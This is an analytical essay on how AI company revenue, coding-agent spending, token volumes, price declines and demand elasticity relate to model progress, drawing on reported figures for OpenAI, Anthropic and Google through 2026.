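Competition for customers between the two companies can't fully explain the slowdown, because their combined growth also slowed. From August to the end of October, their combined run rate rose from $105 billion to about $131 billion, a doubling time of eight or nine months. Google's well-received Neon model came out in late November, too late to explain the slowdown. A shortage of computing capacity may have held sales back, or the surge in demand for coding agents may have begun to fade.

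### Revenue as a monthly or yearly gauge

Anthropic's run rate grew by about 33% a month up to July, by less than 5% a month in August and September, and by 14% in October. Benchmark trends don't show a similar slowdown and recovery in how fast its models improved. Over a few months, one company's revenue mostly reflects how its products compare with its rivals' and how well they suit customers. For example, trouble over data retention can reduce a company's sales without making its model less capable.

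GPT-6.2 is one of the strongest models on benchmarks, but its release in the autumn brought no visible growth in OpenAI's revenue. This also counts against a simple rule that higher scores soon bring a company more revenue. It is weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because OpenAI's customers had good alternatives.

Yearly figures are much more reliable. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times what it had been a year earlier, a doubling time of 3.3 months. An error of 10% in either quarter's revenue would change that doubling time by only about 4%. The same error in September's run rate could hide most of October's growth or make it look nearly twice as large. But there are very few yearly figures. The combined series covers two full years and part of a third, which is enough to show very fast growth but not to date a change of pace to within a few months. The two companies' combined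 quarterly revenue is a reasonable compromise, and OpenAI's own stock-market listing, planned for 2027, should make that series much more reliable.

### When one company takes share

The growth of a single company mixes the growth of its market with gains or losses in its share of that market:

company's growth factor = market's growth factor × growth factor of its share

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5× between the start of 2026 and August. Anthropic's own run rate grew 7.2×, because its share of the combined total also rose 2.06×, from 30% to 62%. If the two companies together are treated as the market, Anthropic's growth overstated the growth in demand for AI. Its run rate doubled about every two and a half months, while the combined run rate doubled about every four. OpenAI's growth understated the market's because OpenAI lost share.

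Adding the companies together removes this problem but introduces a smaller one. When one company grows faster than the other, it makes up more of the total each year, so the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does. In 2025, OpenAI grew from about $6 billion to $20 billion and Anthropic from $1 billion to $9 billion. These rounded figures give combined growth of 4.1×. If each company repeated its 2025 growth rate in 2026, the combined growth would be 5.1×. The pair is now on track for about that rate, so Anthropic's larger weight in the total may fully explain the faster growth in 2026.

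OpenAI and Anthropic could also be taking share from the rest of the industry, in which case even their combined growth overstates the growth in spending on AI. Exponential View's estimates of the industry total could test this, but You and Bye quote only recent ones, of about $175 billion in June and nearly $200 billion by August.

### Better models or wider use

You and Bye ask whether revenue grows because models improve or because existing capability reaches more users. The answer affects how to interpret revenue alongside benchmarks. Revenue is a noisy measure of progress if better models drive the growth, but it mostly measures how widely people use AI if the growth comes from existing capability reaching more users.

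One can write the question as an equation. Let K be what customers would eventually pay each year for models of today's capability, once everyone who could benefit was using them fully. Let s be the fraction of that spending which has been reached so far. Then revenue is R = K × s, and

growth rate of R = growth rate of K + growth rate of s

Better models raise K, and wider adoption raises s. If models stopped improving, K would stop growing, apart from changes in prices and the wider economy, and further growth would have to come from s. In the usual S-shaped pattern of adoption, s grows at a rate of r(1 − s), which starts near the initial rate r and falls towards zero as s approaches 1.

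If progress halted, the two views would differ only on how long revenue would keep rising. If customers take up each new model quickly, so that s is already close to 1, growth would stop within months. If s is small, growth could continue for years. You and Bye lean towards a small s. They argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $300 billion a year and capability then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. This implies that s would be at most about 0.3 at the time of the freeze.

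The two views differ more sharply if models keep improving. You and Bye describe one possibility in which AI behaves like earlier technologies. Growth falls from 3× a year to 2×, then to 50%, and then to the 20 to 30% typical of mature technology companies, because the market fills up however much the models improve. In the other possibility, each new level of capability opens a new market with its own S-curve, and revenue keeps growing quickly for as long as the models improve. At 3× a year, the two companies' combined revenue would equal the output of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't offer that as a forecast, but it means growth must slow within a few years unless AI transforms the whole economy.

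Revenue growth so far fits a series of S-curves. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents brought a second surge in early 2026, and the slower growth since the summer could be the start of a similar slowdown. In both cases the models kept improving after revenue growth had slowed. Revenue may therefore respond mainly to models crossing particular thresholds of usefulness, and much less to the steady gains in between. Two surges are too few to be confident of this, and the second may not be over.

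Anthropic's revenue growth seems to have come mostly from existing customers spending more. The company reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, as Rijo notes, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now pay, as a group, about nine times what they paid then. Total revenue grew 12.3×. If the two figures cover the same period, those customers supplied almost three quarters of the latest revenue (9 / 12.3 = 73%). The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year also rose, from about 950 to 11,900, but some of these were existing customers who crossed the threshold by spending more.

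New customers therefore explain only a small part of the increase. Existing customers may have spent more because better models could do more of their work, which is progress, or because they gave the same tools to more of their staff, which is diffusion. Separating the two would require data on spending per user and the dates when each customer moved to a new model, which neither company publishes.

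## Software development, where spending follows benchmark scores most closely

The effects of better models and wider use are easier to separate within a single field, such as software development. The benchmarks test it heavily, both companies sell coding agents, and there are enough figures on those agents to compare with model releases.

### Why software should be the best case

Coding benchmarks use much the same material as a developer's job: existing code, an instruction and a test to pass. A law or medical exam covers a much smaller part of what a lawyer or doctor does. Code is also already text, so an agent can start without anyone converting records or describing a physical situation.

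Developers took up agents first partly because they can check an agent's code by running it, according to DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). They already work at a computer with clear tasks and test results, so they can tell more easily than other office workers whether an agent has finished the job. An individual developer can also install an agent and start paying the same day, while a hospital may need months of legal and security review.

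Coding scores and spending rise together partly because AI developers train their models heavily on code, which raises both scores and revenue. The close match in software is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks predict spending in other fields.

### How much of AI use is coding

In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage but only 4% of US jobs. The Decoder reports that coding was the most common use in February, at 35%.

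Figures for chat alone are a misleading measure of coding. Code and technical work made up only about a sixth of what Claude produced in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but that count excludes Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding had been moving out of chat and into automated use through the API, which lets other software call a model. Coding's share of chat could therefore fall while coding as a whole was growing.

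Coding's share of revenue is probably higher than its share of conversations, because customers pay by the token. A chat that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and one that ends in an explanation uses about a fifth as many. If 30% of conversations were about coding and each used three times as many tokens as a non-coding conversation, coding would account for 56% of all tokens. Claude Code users also choose expensive models more often, using Opus in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

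Claude Code accounted for just under a quarter of Anthropic's revenue growth between January and July. If the revenue figures count only Claude Code itself, they don't support VentureBeat's description of Anthropic's growth as "to a remarkable degree, a single-product story". Claude Code's run rate rose from about $2.5 billion in February to about $14.4 billion in late July, while the company's rose from $14 billion to $65 billion. Claude Code's share therefore rose from 18% to 22%.

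Some of the remaining revenue comes from coding too, because other companies build coding tools on Anthropic's models. One of these tools is Cursor, a code editor with more than $3 billion in annual revenue, according to the forum post *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*. Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue is therefore above 22%, but these figures aren't enough to calculate it. Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's would count some money twice, because Cursor pays part of its revenue to model developers. A total for the sector would also have to include GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

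### Growth spurts and model releases

Claude Code became generally available in May 2025 and reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic said the run rate was over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year (quoted in Willison, 2026). The later figures are from DoNews, and those from July onwards are estimates by TickerTrends, a data tracker.

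User numbers over time are available for OpenAI's agent, Codex, but revenue over time is not. Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026, according to Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), and more than 5 million by June 2, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

| Date | Claude Code run rate | Codex weekly users | Releases at about that time |
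|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1B or more | | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Start of 2026 | About $1.25B or less | 0.6M | Cowork preview |
| Mid-February | Over $2.5B | Under 1M | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex desktop app |
| End of March | Over $6B | | |
| End of April | Over $10B | | GPT-5.5 |
| June | Over $14B | 5M | |
| Mid-July | $14.4B | 8M | GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work |
| August | $15.1B | 20M | |

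Claude Code's revenue doubled every six or seven weeks in the first half of 2026, while METR's time horizon doubled every 110 to 131 days, less than half as fast. Claude Code's growth then slowed sharply. Its run rate rose only from $14.26 billion to $15.12 billion between July 6 and August 10, a doubling time of about 14 months. Scores and spending both rose over the whole period, but the pace of one was a poor predictor of the pace of the other.

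DoNews attributes the July stall to a shortage of new users. Developers were the easiest people to win over, and most of the willing ones had joined by then, which is how adoption ordinarily slows. Competition also mattered. Over the four weeks to August 10, Claude Code grew 5.2% and Codex grew 20.8%, according to TickerTrends. By late August, OpenAI's business revenue had risen about 50% in the quarter, compared with 35% for the whole company, so total spending on coding agents may have kept rising while spending on Claude Code stalled.

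PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written in the second quarter, put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54% and argued that a better rival model would not easily displace a tool so deeply built into companies' systems. Events over the summer suggest that new spending, at least, shifts more easily than the report predicted.

The sharpest rise in use around a model release is also the hardest to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and use of its agents grew 2.5-fold in a week, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. On the same day, OpenAI folded Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office staff. User counts from July onwards cover both products, and OpenAI also loosened its usage limits. Any of these changes could have raised the count without a better model. Even before the merger, about 20% of Codex users were knowledge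 workers who weren't developers, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers, so Codex's user count is becoming a poorer measure of coding.

### Did coding agents cross a threshold?

The threshold of usefulness that You and Bye place around the release of Opus 4.5 could produce a jump in spending even if models were improving steadily. Suppose a task takes a programmer H minutes by hand, and giving it to an agent costs C minutes of instruction and checking. The agent succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the programmer does the task by hand. The expected saving is

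H − (C + (1 − p)H) = pH − C

so delegating saves time only if p is greater than C/H. For a one-hour task with 30 minutes of instruction and checking, the agent must succeed more than half the time. At a 45% success rate the programmer loses three minutes per task on average, and at 55% the programmer gains three. If many tasks break even at about the same success rate, a small improvement makes the agent worth using on all of them at once. If the break-even points are spread out, spending grows smoothly. (An agent below the break-even point would also slow its users down, as the tools in METR's 2025 trial did.)

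The timing supports the idea of a threshold. Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $1 billion by November and was roughly $1.25 billion or less at New Year, so it grew by at most about a quarter in between. It then doubled in six weeks. Percentage growth along a single S-curve only falls, so something new must have caused the acceleration. The obvious candidate is Opus 4.5, released in late November. The delay of several weeks could reflect the holidays or the time it took for word to spread.

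The number of users is less clear evidence of a threshold. Anthropic said that Claude Code's weekly users had also doubled since January 1, so revenue per user barely rose. Most of the early growth therefore came from new users, not from existing users handing over much more of their work, which should have raised revenue per user sharply. A better model may have attracted the new users, but publicity may have too.

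Codex offers a partial replication. Huxiu reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, matched Opus 4.6 on a general index of model ability and beat it on a leading coding benchmark. Codex then went from under 1 million weekly users to 5 million in about four months. This is roughly what we would expect if there is a threshold and a second company grows rapidly once its model reaches it. But OpenAI launched the Codex desktop app in the same month as the model, so the growth can't all be attributed to the better model.

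Price increases also make the spring surge look more like a change in capability than it was. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison notes that both companies released new models at higher API prices in April and had begun charging enterprise customers API prices instead of giving them steep discounts. Some of Claude Code's growth after that may have come from customers paying more for the same work. Willison takes the higher prices as a sign that the companies had found a product customers badly wanted, but they still mean that revenue grew faster than use.

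### Comparison with the launch of ChatGPT

Claude Code's revenue grew about elevenfold in the first half of 2026, but its growth then slowed within weeks. OpenAI's revenue grew by roughly the same factor over all of 2023, after ChatGPT's launch.

The coding surge is better evidence than ChatGPT's success that capability drives spending. ChatGPT was a new product whose chat window made models much easier to use, so the interface may explain a large part of its success. Claude Code had already been on sale for six months when Opus 4.5 arrived, and the model changed much more than the product did.

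Coding agents also turned use into revenue more readily than ChatGPT did. Willison notes that in February 2026 ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, but only 50 million of them, or 5.6%, were paying consumer subscribers. At $10 to $20 a month each, those subscribers would bring in $6 billion to $12 billion a year. Claude Code alone passed the top of that range by June. ChatGPT's popularity showed that people liked the models, but it was much weaker evidence of how much they valued the models' work.

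Company records could show whether a capability threshold or ordinary diffusion drove the growth. Customers moved to Opus 4.5 at different times, so if the model crossed a threshold, each customer's spending should have jumped soon after its own switch, whether in November or March. If diffusion drove the growth, spending would depend mainly on how long the customer had used Claude Code, and little on when it switched. The records could also identify people who tried an agent in mid-2025, gave up and came back in January. They had already heard of the product, so publicity is a poor explanation for their return.

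### Health care and other office work

Health care provides a contrast, because models have reached passing scores on medical licensing questions since 2023. In Anthropic's June data, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24. Relative to wages, the gap was about 57-fold.

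Anthropic singles out pharmacists as an extreme case. Conversations in the top third of occupations by wage generally use about twice as many tokens as those in the bottom third. Tokens per conversation also don't measure total spending, since many short conversations can add up. But the case shows how a model can answer questions about a field well and still bring in little revenue from it. A pharmacist may need only a quick answer about a drug, and the rest of the job involves patients, stock and legal responsibility.

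Spending on office work outside coding is low too. Employers spend less than $75 a month on average for each enterprise Claude user who doesn't code (Rijo 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). That is less than $900 a year, or about 13 hours of a pharmacist's pay. Many managers use Claude, but mostly for work other than managing. They hold 7% of US jobs and made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, yet management tasks account for only 4% of Claude sessions.

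These fields may only be behind software development. Rijo, citing Anthropic's filing, reports that Cowork's early adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same age. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, suggests that a delay is likely because the most valuable uses often required companies to reorganize roles and workplaces, which takes longer than installing a coding agent. If these fields are following the same path, their spending per user should start to climb as coding's did. Rapid growth in the number of users would not be enough to show this, because ChatGPT had that for years while few of its users paid.

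### Does the spending produce more software?

Revenue from coding tools measures what companies buy, which may be more than they can use. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%. The survey covers AI in general, and cost savings are a poor measure for software teams that use AI to build more rather than to cut staff. Still, the survey shows that many buyers had not yet seen much return.

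The best industry-wide figure on output is for commits, the saved changes that programmers make to a codebase. In February 2026, Claude Code accounted for 1 in 25 commits on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Just Raised $30 Billion* (2026). Customers were therefore using it, but it raised the total number of commits by at most about 4%, and by less if programmers would have written some of them anyway.

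Claude Code's revenue then grew 5.6-fold by June. If its commits had grown as fast while everyone else's stayed constant, they would have reached about 19% of the total. A much lower share would suggest that spending had grown faster than output, although higher prices and harder tasks could also explain the difference.

More commits don't necessarily mean more finished software. Anthropic employees produced more code as they adopted agents, but *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck. If the same is true elsewhere, unreviewed code could pile up, or teams could release it with less checking and spend more time on repairs. Commit counts would rise in both cases, but the number of releases and new apps would reveal the first problem, and the share of releases that need urgent fixes would reveal the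 second.

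## Token use and falling prices

A company's AI bill can rise because the company buys more tokens or because tokens cost more. The bill can also stay flat while the company gets far more for its money. Counting tokens avoids the problem of price but measures work poorly, though Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calls tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption.

### How fast token volumes have grown

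Google has reported the tokens it processes across all its products for three years in a row. The latest total, from *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), is more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) a month. Google also reports a narrower figure, which covers direct API use by customers, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists this figure by quarter.

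| Series | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2024 to May 2025 | 9.7 trillion a month | 480 trillion | 2.1 months |
| Google, all products, May 2025 to May 2026 | 480 trillion a month | 3,200 trillion | 4.4 months |
| Google API, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 7 billion a minute | Almost 32 billion | 5.5 months |
| Google's own developer tools, March to May 2026 | 0.5 trillion a day | 3 trillion | About 3 weeks |

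The total for all products is the least informative of these. In May 2026 Google's API was handling about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 830 trillion a month, which is only a quarter of the total. Much of the rest comes from products such as Search, where Google decides how often to show an AI answer and the user pays nothing for it. The total also grows unevenly. It doubled between May and June 2025, then grew by only a third, to 1.3 quadrillion, by that autumn, a slowdown The Decoder pointed out at the time. The number of people using Google's products can't have doubled in a month, so new AI features or longer answers are more likely explanations.

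The API series is steadier. It grew by 43%, 60%, 38% and 45% in successive quarters. The fastest growth came in early 2026, when spending on coding agents also rose sharply, but that match may be due to rounding. Google gave the figure for the end of 2025 as "over 10 billion". If the true number was 10.9 billion, growth was 56% in that quarter and 47% in the next, so it did not accelerate in early 2026.

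Google's API growth held up after the summer. In October, Alphabet reported growth of 40% a quarter, a rate at which tokens double about every six months. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was doubling every eight or nine months, so demand for AI as a whole may have slowed less than those two companies' sales. But Google sells a lot of cheap models, so its token volume could grow quickly without bringing in much revenue.

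Other companies have disclosed too little to calculate a growth rate. Ifrah puts OpenAI at 15 billion tokens a minute in spring 2026, close to the 16 billion a minute that Google's API handled in the first quarter. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which sells access to OpenAI's and other companies' models, processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, took most of 2025 to process the same amount. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at MIT, Boston University and Microsoft, reports both the Azure and OpenRouter figures.

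OpenRouter is small, and programming makes up nearly half of its recent use, but its data show which models customers choose and what they pay. Demirer and colleagues used these data to study model releases and found that total token use almost never jumped after a major release, as it should if capability drove use directly. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly one for one, and total use stayed on its existing trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but much less capable than the best models, seemed to bring in new use. These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, so other events may have affected the results. Still, they suggest that token volume responds at least as much to low prices as to record benchmark scores.

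### What a token count adds together

Developers meter input tokens, which the customer sends; output tokens, which the model writes; and often reasoning tokens, which the model produces while working towards an answer. Some input tokens are cached, which means the provider has already processed the same text and can reuse that work and charge less.

Agents use a great many input tokens because they usually send the model the whole history of the job at every step. If each step adds k tokens to that history, a job of n steps uses

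k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2

input tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, a 10-step job uses 55,000 and a 100-step job uses about 5 million. The longer job has ten times as many steps but uses 92 times as many tokens. In practice agents shorten their histories to limit this, but the basic effect remains, and it makes token use grow faster than the amount of work.

Longer reasoning about the same question also adds tokens. The Decoder therefore argues that Google's token totals mostly reflect computing effort and have grown faster than actual use.

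Better models can also do the same work with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes an Epoch AI comparison of models on a set of university-level maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting and solved about 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score at its low setting with 5 million. At that pace, the tokens needed for a fixed result halve every 2.6 months. A customer's AI use, measured in tokens, would fall sharply even if they kept giving it the same problems.

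A token also counts the same whichever model produced it. On OpenRouter, the most expensive tenth of models cost 50 to 150 times as much as the cheapest tenth. In January 2025, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on an index of benchmark results. By December, that score had risen to 0.44 as customers moved to better models, an improvement that token counts don't measure.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

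Researchers usually measure AI's falling cost by the constant-performance price, the lowest price customers can pay for a fixed level of capability. They pick a benchmark score, such as GPT-4's, and record the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. It fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last.

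Demirer and colleagues reached a similar figure with different data. They found that the price of a GPT-4-class model had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, or 32-fold a year. GPT-4 originally cost $30 per million input tokens, so a thousandfold drop would bring the price to 3 cents.

These prices are per token. The cost of an answer falls more slowly if the cheaper model needs more tokens to reach it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of getting one correct solution, fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of maths problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder maths competition. gu-log reports that more recent Epoch AI work found declines of 5 to 10 times a year.

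| What the estimate measures | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token, six benchmarks (Epoch AI) | 9× to 900× | 1.2 to 3.8 months |
| Price per token, GPT-4 level in science (Epoch AI) | 40× | 2.3 months |
| Price per token, GPT-4 class (Demirer and colleagues) | 32× | 2.4 months |
| Cost per correct answer, MATH 500 | 24.5× | 2.6 months |
| Cost per correct answer, AIME 2024 | 3.2× | 7.1 months |
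| Inference cost (Epoch AI, as reported by gu-log) | 5× to 10× | 3.6 to 5.2 months |

A price fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year is probably the safest estimate of what customers save on the same work, because it accounts for changes in token use. Even that may be too high, because the cheapest model at a given score is often open-source, and many customers choose closed models instead. On OpenRouter, open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, but they accounted for only a quarter of the tokens used there in December 2025. Either the benchmarks miss something customers care about, or customers will pay ten times as much for reasons such as privacy, support and reputation. In both cases, many customers haven't had the full price cut in these estimates.

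Some of the fall also comes from competition rather than better technology. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that the decline sped up around May 2024. Du attributes the faster decline to competition, and sales did become much less concentrated over three years. But the timing doesn't establish the cause, and cheaper ways of running models could have produced the same pattern.

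### The newest models and the cost of a whole task

Prices for the best available model have fallen much less. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50 in September 2026, according to *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026). Over three and a half years, the input price fell by two thirds and the output price by only a sixth, or about 5% a year.

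Customers can also pay more per token than GPT-4 ever cost. In late September, OpenAI introduced an Ultrafast version of Astra at six times the standard price, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026). At September's standard prices, that comes to $60 and $300 per million tokens. The same event showed how quickly the price of the previous month's best performance falls, because OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to Astra's level at a fifth of the price.

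The cost of a whole task has often risen. At Astra's standard price, the input tokens for the 10-step job above would cost 55 cents, and those for the 100-step job about $50. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post by the makers of a price index, found that caching saves 66% on average where providers offer it, which would cut the longer job's input cost to about $17. That is still far more than a chat answer costs, but the agent may have replaced hours of a programmer's work. Pichai said that by May 2026 many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year.

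The average price customers pay depends on how they respond to all these choices. On OpenRouter, the average price per token stayed roughly flat through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Customers mainly used progress to get better models at the same price. But Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) cites spending data from Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, showing a fourfold fall in a year. Caching may explain part of the difference. OpenRouter's average excludes caching discounts, but companies' bills include them, so a shift towards agents that reread the same text would lower only Ramp's average. The two sources also cover different customers.

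### How a price cut changes revenue

Revenue is price times quantity, R = P × Q, so the effect of a price cut depends on how much more customers buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, then Q = A × P^(−ε), where A is the strength of demand at a given price, and

R = A × P^(1−ε)

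With A unchanged, a price change multiplies revenue by (new price / old price)^(1−ε). A 90% price cut has very different effects depending on ε:

| ε | Quantity | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×3.2 | ×0.32 |
| 1 | ×10 | ×1 |
| 1.5 | ×32 | ×3.2 |

In all three cases the lower price alone leads customers to buy more tokens, even though the models are no better. A lower price raises revenue only if ε is above 1. If ε is exactly 1, price changes don't affect revenue, so all revenue growth comes from A, which rises when models improve or more people learn to use them.

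The formula also gives a test of whether cheaper AI alone could explain the revenue boom. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate grew 4.7× in 2025. Suppose that A stayed constant and the price of a given capability fell tenfold. Then

ε = 1 + ln 4.7 / ln 10 ≈ 1.7

With a 40-fold price fall, the elasticity ε would be about 1.4. If the true elasticity is lower, demand must also have grown for other reasons.

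### Measured elasticities

Comparing expensive and cheap models gives a misleading elasticity, because better models both cost more and attract more use. Demirer and colleagues got 0.55 when they adjusted only for the date. To hold quality fixed, they compared companies that host the same open-source model at different prices, which raised the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity.

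The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5. The data therefore can't show whether a host that cuts its price gains or loses revenue.

This elasticity is for a single host, not the whole market. If a host cuts its price by 10%, its token use rises by about 12%, but much of that increase comes from rival hosts of the same model. If every host cut its price at once, total use would rise by a smaller percentage. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market's elasticity is well below 1 in the short run, so such a cut would reduce total spending at first. OpenRouter also chooses the host automatically for some requests, partly by price, which could make customers look more sensitive to price than they are.

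Other estimates have similar limits. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* (whoisnnamdi) also used OpenRouter data and found an elasticity of almost exactly 1, but this is only weak confirmation because the data overlap. Tunguz (2025) infers that demand is not very sensitive to price, because open-source models kept a stable share of 22 to 25% for most of a year despite being 10 to 100 times cheaper. The stable share shows how reluctant customers are to switch models, but not how much more AI they would buy if every model became cheaper.

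Lisk (2026) modelled 27 weeks of OpenRouter demand, with open-source and proprietary models in separate groups. Among the ten most-used models, a 10% price rise for one raised use of another in the same group by only about 1.3% on average. Lisk's demand model could also give an elasticity for the whole market, but the result would depend on the number of potential customers who buy nothing on OpenRouter, which Lisk had to assume.

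All of these estimates are short-run, based on price differences over days or weeks, while a company may need a year to redesign a product around cheaper AI. Demirer and colleagues say that the long-run elasticity could be much higher and that the huge growth in token use fits this view. That growth would also fit a low elasticity with rapidly improving models. In October 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) still used the elasticities from the December 2025 study.

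Falling prices could explain all of 2025's revenue growth if the long-run figure were 1.4 to 1.7, which is possible but has no direct support. Better models and wider use probably caused much of the growth.

### Which way each measure errs

The elasticity formula also applies to a whole task, whose cost is the price per token times the number of tokens it takes. If ε is below 1, as the short-run evidence suggests for the whole market, the main changes push the two measures in these directions:

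| Change | Token count | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token falls | Up | Down |
| Each task takes more tokens | Up | Up |
| A new model needs fewer tokens for the same task | Down | Down |
| A better model replaces an old one at the same cost per task | No direct effect | No direct effect |

If ε is above 1, all the effects on revenue reverse, and so do the effects of tokens per task on the token count. A lower price per token raises the token count whether ε is above or below 1. Customers who don't pay by the token, such as people using Search, have no reason to cut back when answers get longer, so their token count rises in proportion to answer length.

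Over a year or more, revenue is a safer measure of demand than token growth. Revenue becomes less sensitive to price as the price elasticity of demand (ε) approaches 1, and the available estimates are close enough to 1 that the direction of the remaining error is uncertain. Revenue probably understates demand in the months after a price cut and overstates it after price rises like those of April 2026. Token growth includes all the extra use that lower prices cause, and for agents it also includes a lot of repeated reading of the same text.

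### Adjusting for price

Economists have the same problem when they measure purchases of computers, and they divide spending by a price index to estimate the quantity bought. For AI, the result depends almost entirely on which index is used. The table applies three indexes to the 4.7× growth in OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue run rate in 2025.

| Assumed fall in prices | Growth in quantity | Doubling time |
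|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7× | 5.4 months |
| 10× a year | 47× | 2.2 months |
| 40× a year | 188× | 1.6 months |

A conventional price index would give a result near the first row. It tracks the price of each product from one period to the next, averages the changes, and chains the averages together. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize* uses an index of this kind, covering 1,752 products from 44 vendors. But developers of closed models rarely change a model's price after launch. On OpenRouter, weighted by use, fewer than 1% of their prices changed in a typical week. They often launch the next model at the same price instead, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. An index that only compares each model with itself shows no change in these cases, even though customers get a better model for the same price.

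Constant-performance prices account for improvements in models, but they can overstate how much prices have fallen for customers. They track the cheapest model with a given score, which most customers don't buy. They also cover capabilities that a customer may have little use for. On OpenRouter, programmers mostly choose models near the top of the range, while people translating text choose much weaker ones and pay about 17 cents per million input tokens. A fair index would weight the price fall at each level of capability by how much customers spend at that level.

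Even a well-weighted index of this kind would be a poor test of the rates of progress measured by benchmarks, because benchmark scores determine which models count as equally good. If developers trained a cheap model to do well on a benchmark without making it more useful, the measured price would fall and the estimated quantity of AI would rise. The economic series would then match the benchmarks partly because it was calculated using their scores.

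Pricing finished work would avoid this problem. An index could track what companies pay for a code change that their engineers accept, or for a customer query that staff don't have to reopen, and weight each kind of job by spending. Longer reasoning and repeated reading would then raise the measured price unless they also produced more accepted work. Large customers are best placed to build such an index because they know what each job cost and whether they kept the result.

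## Limited computing capacity and investor-funded demand

Revenue understates demand when a company lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants to buy, and overstates it when investors are paying part of the customers' bills. OpenAI and Anthropic show signs of both problems, and adjusting revenue for price doesn't correct either one.

### Customers the labs could not serve

By April 2026 Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes outages and usage limits for paying customers, including a cap during peak hours. OpenAI responded by promising to double its own usage limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had knowingly risked a shortage. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, and Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company.

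Anthropic relaxed its usage limits when it got more chips, which is the clearest sign that a chip shortage had caused them. When it rented Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits, ended the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers and raised API limits for its Opus models, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the rent is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic would have little reason to pay that much if it already had idle chips.

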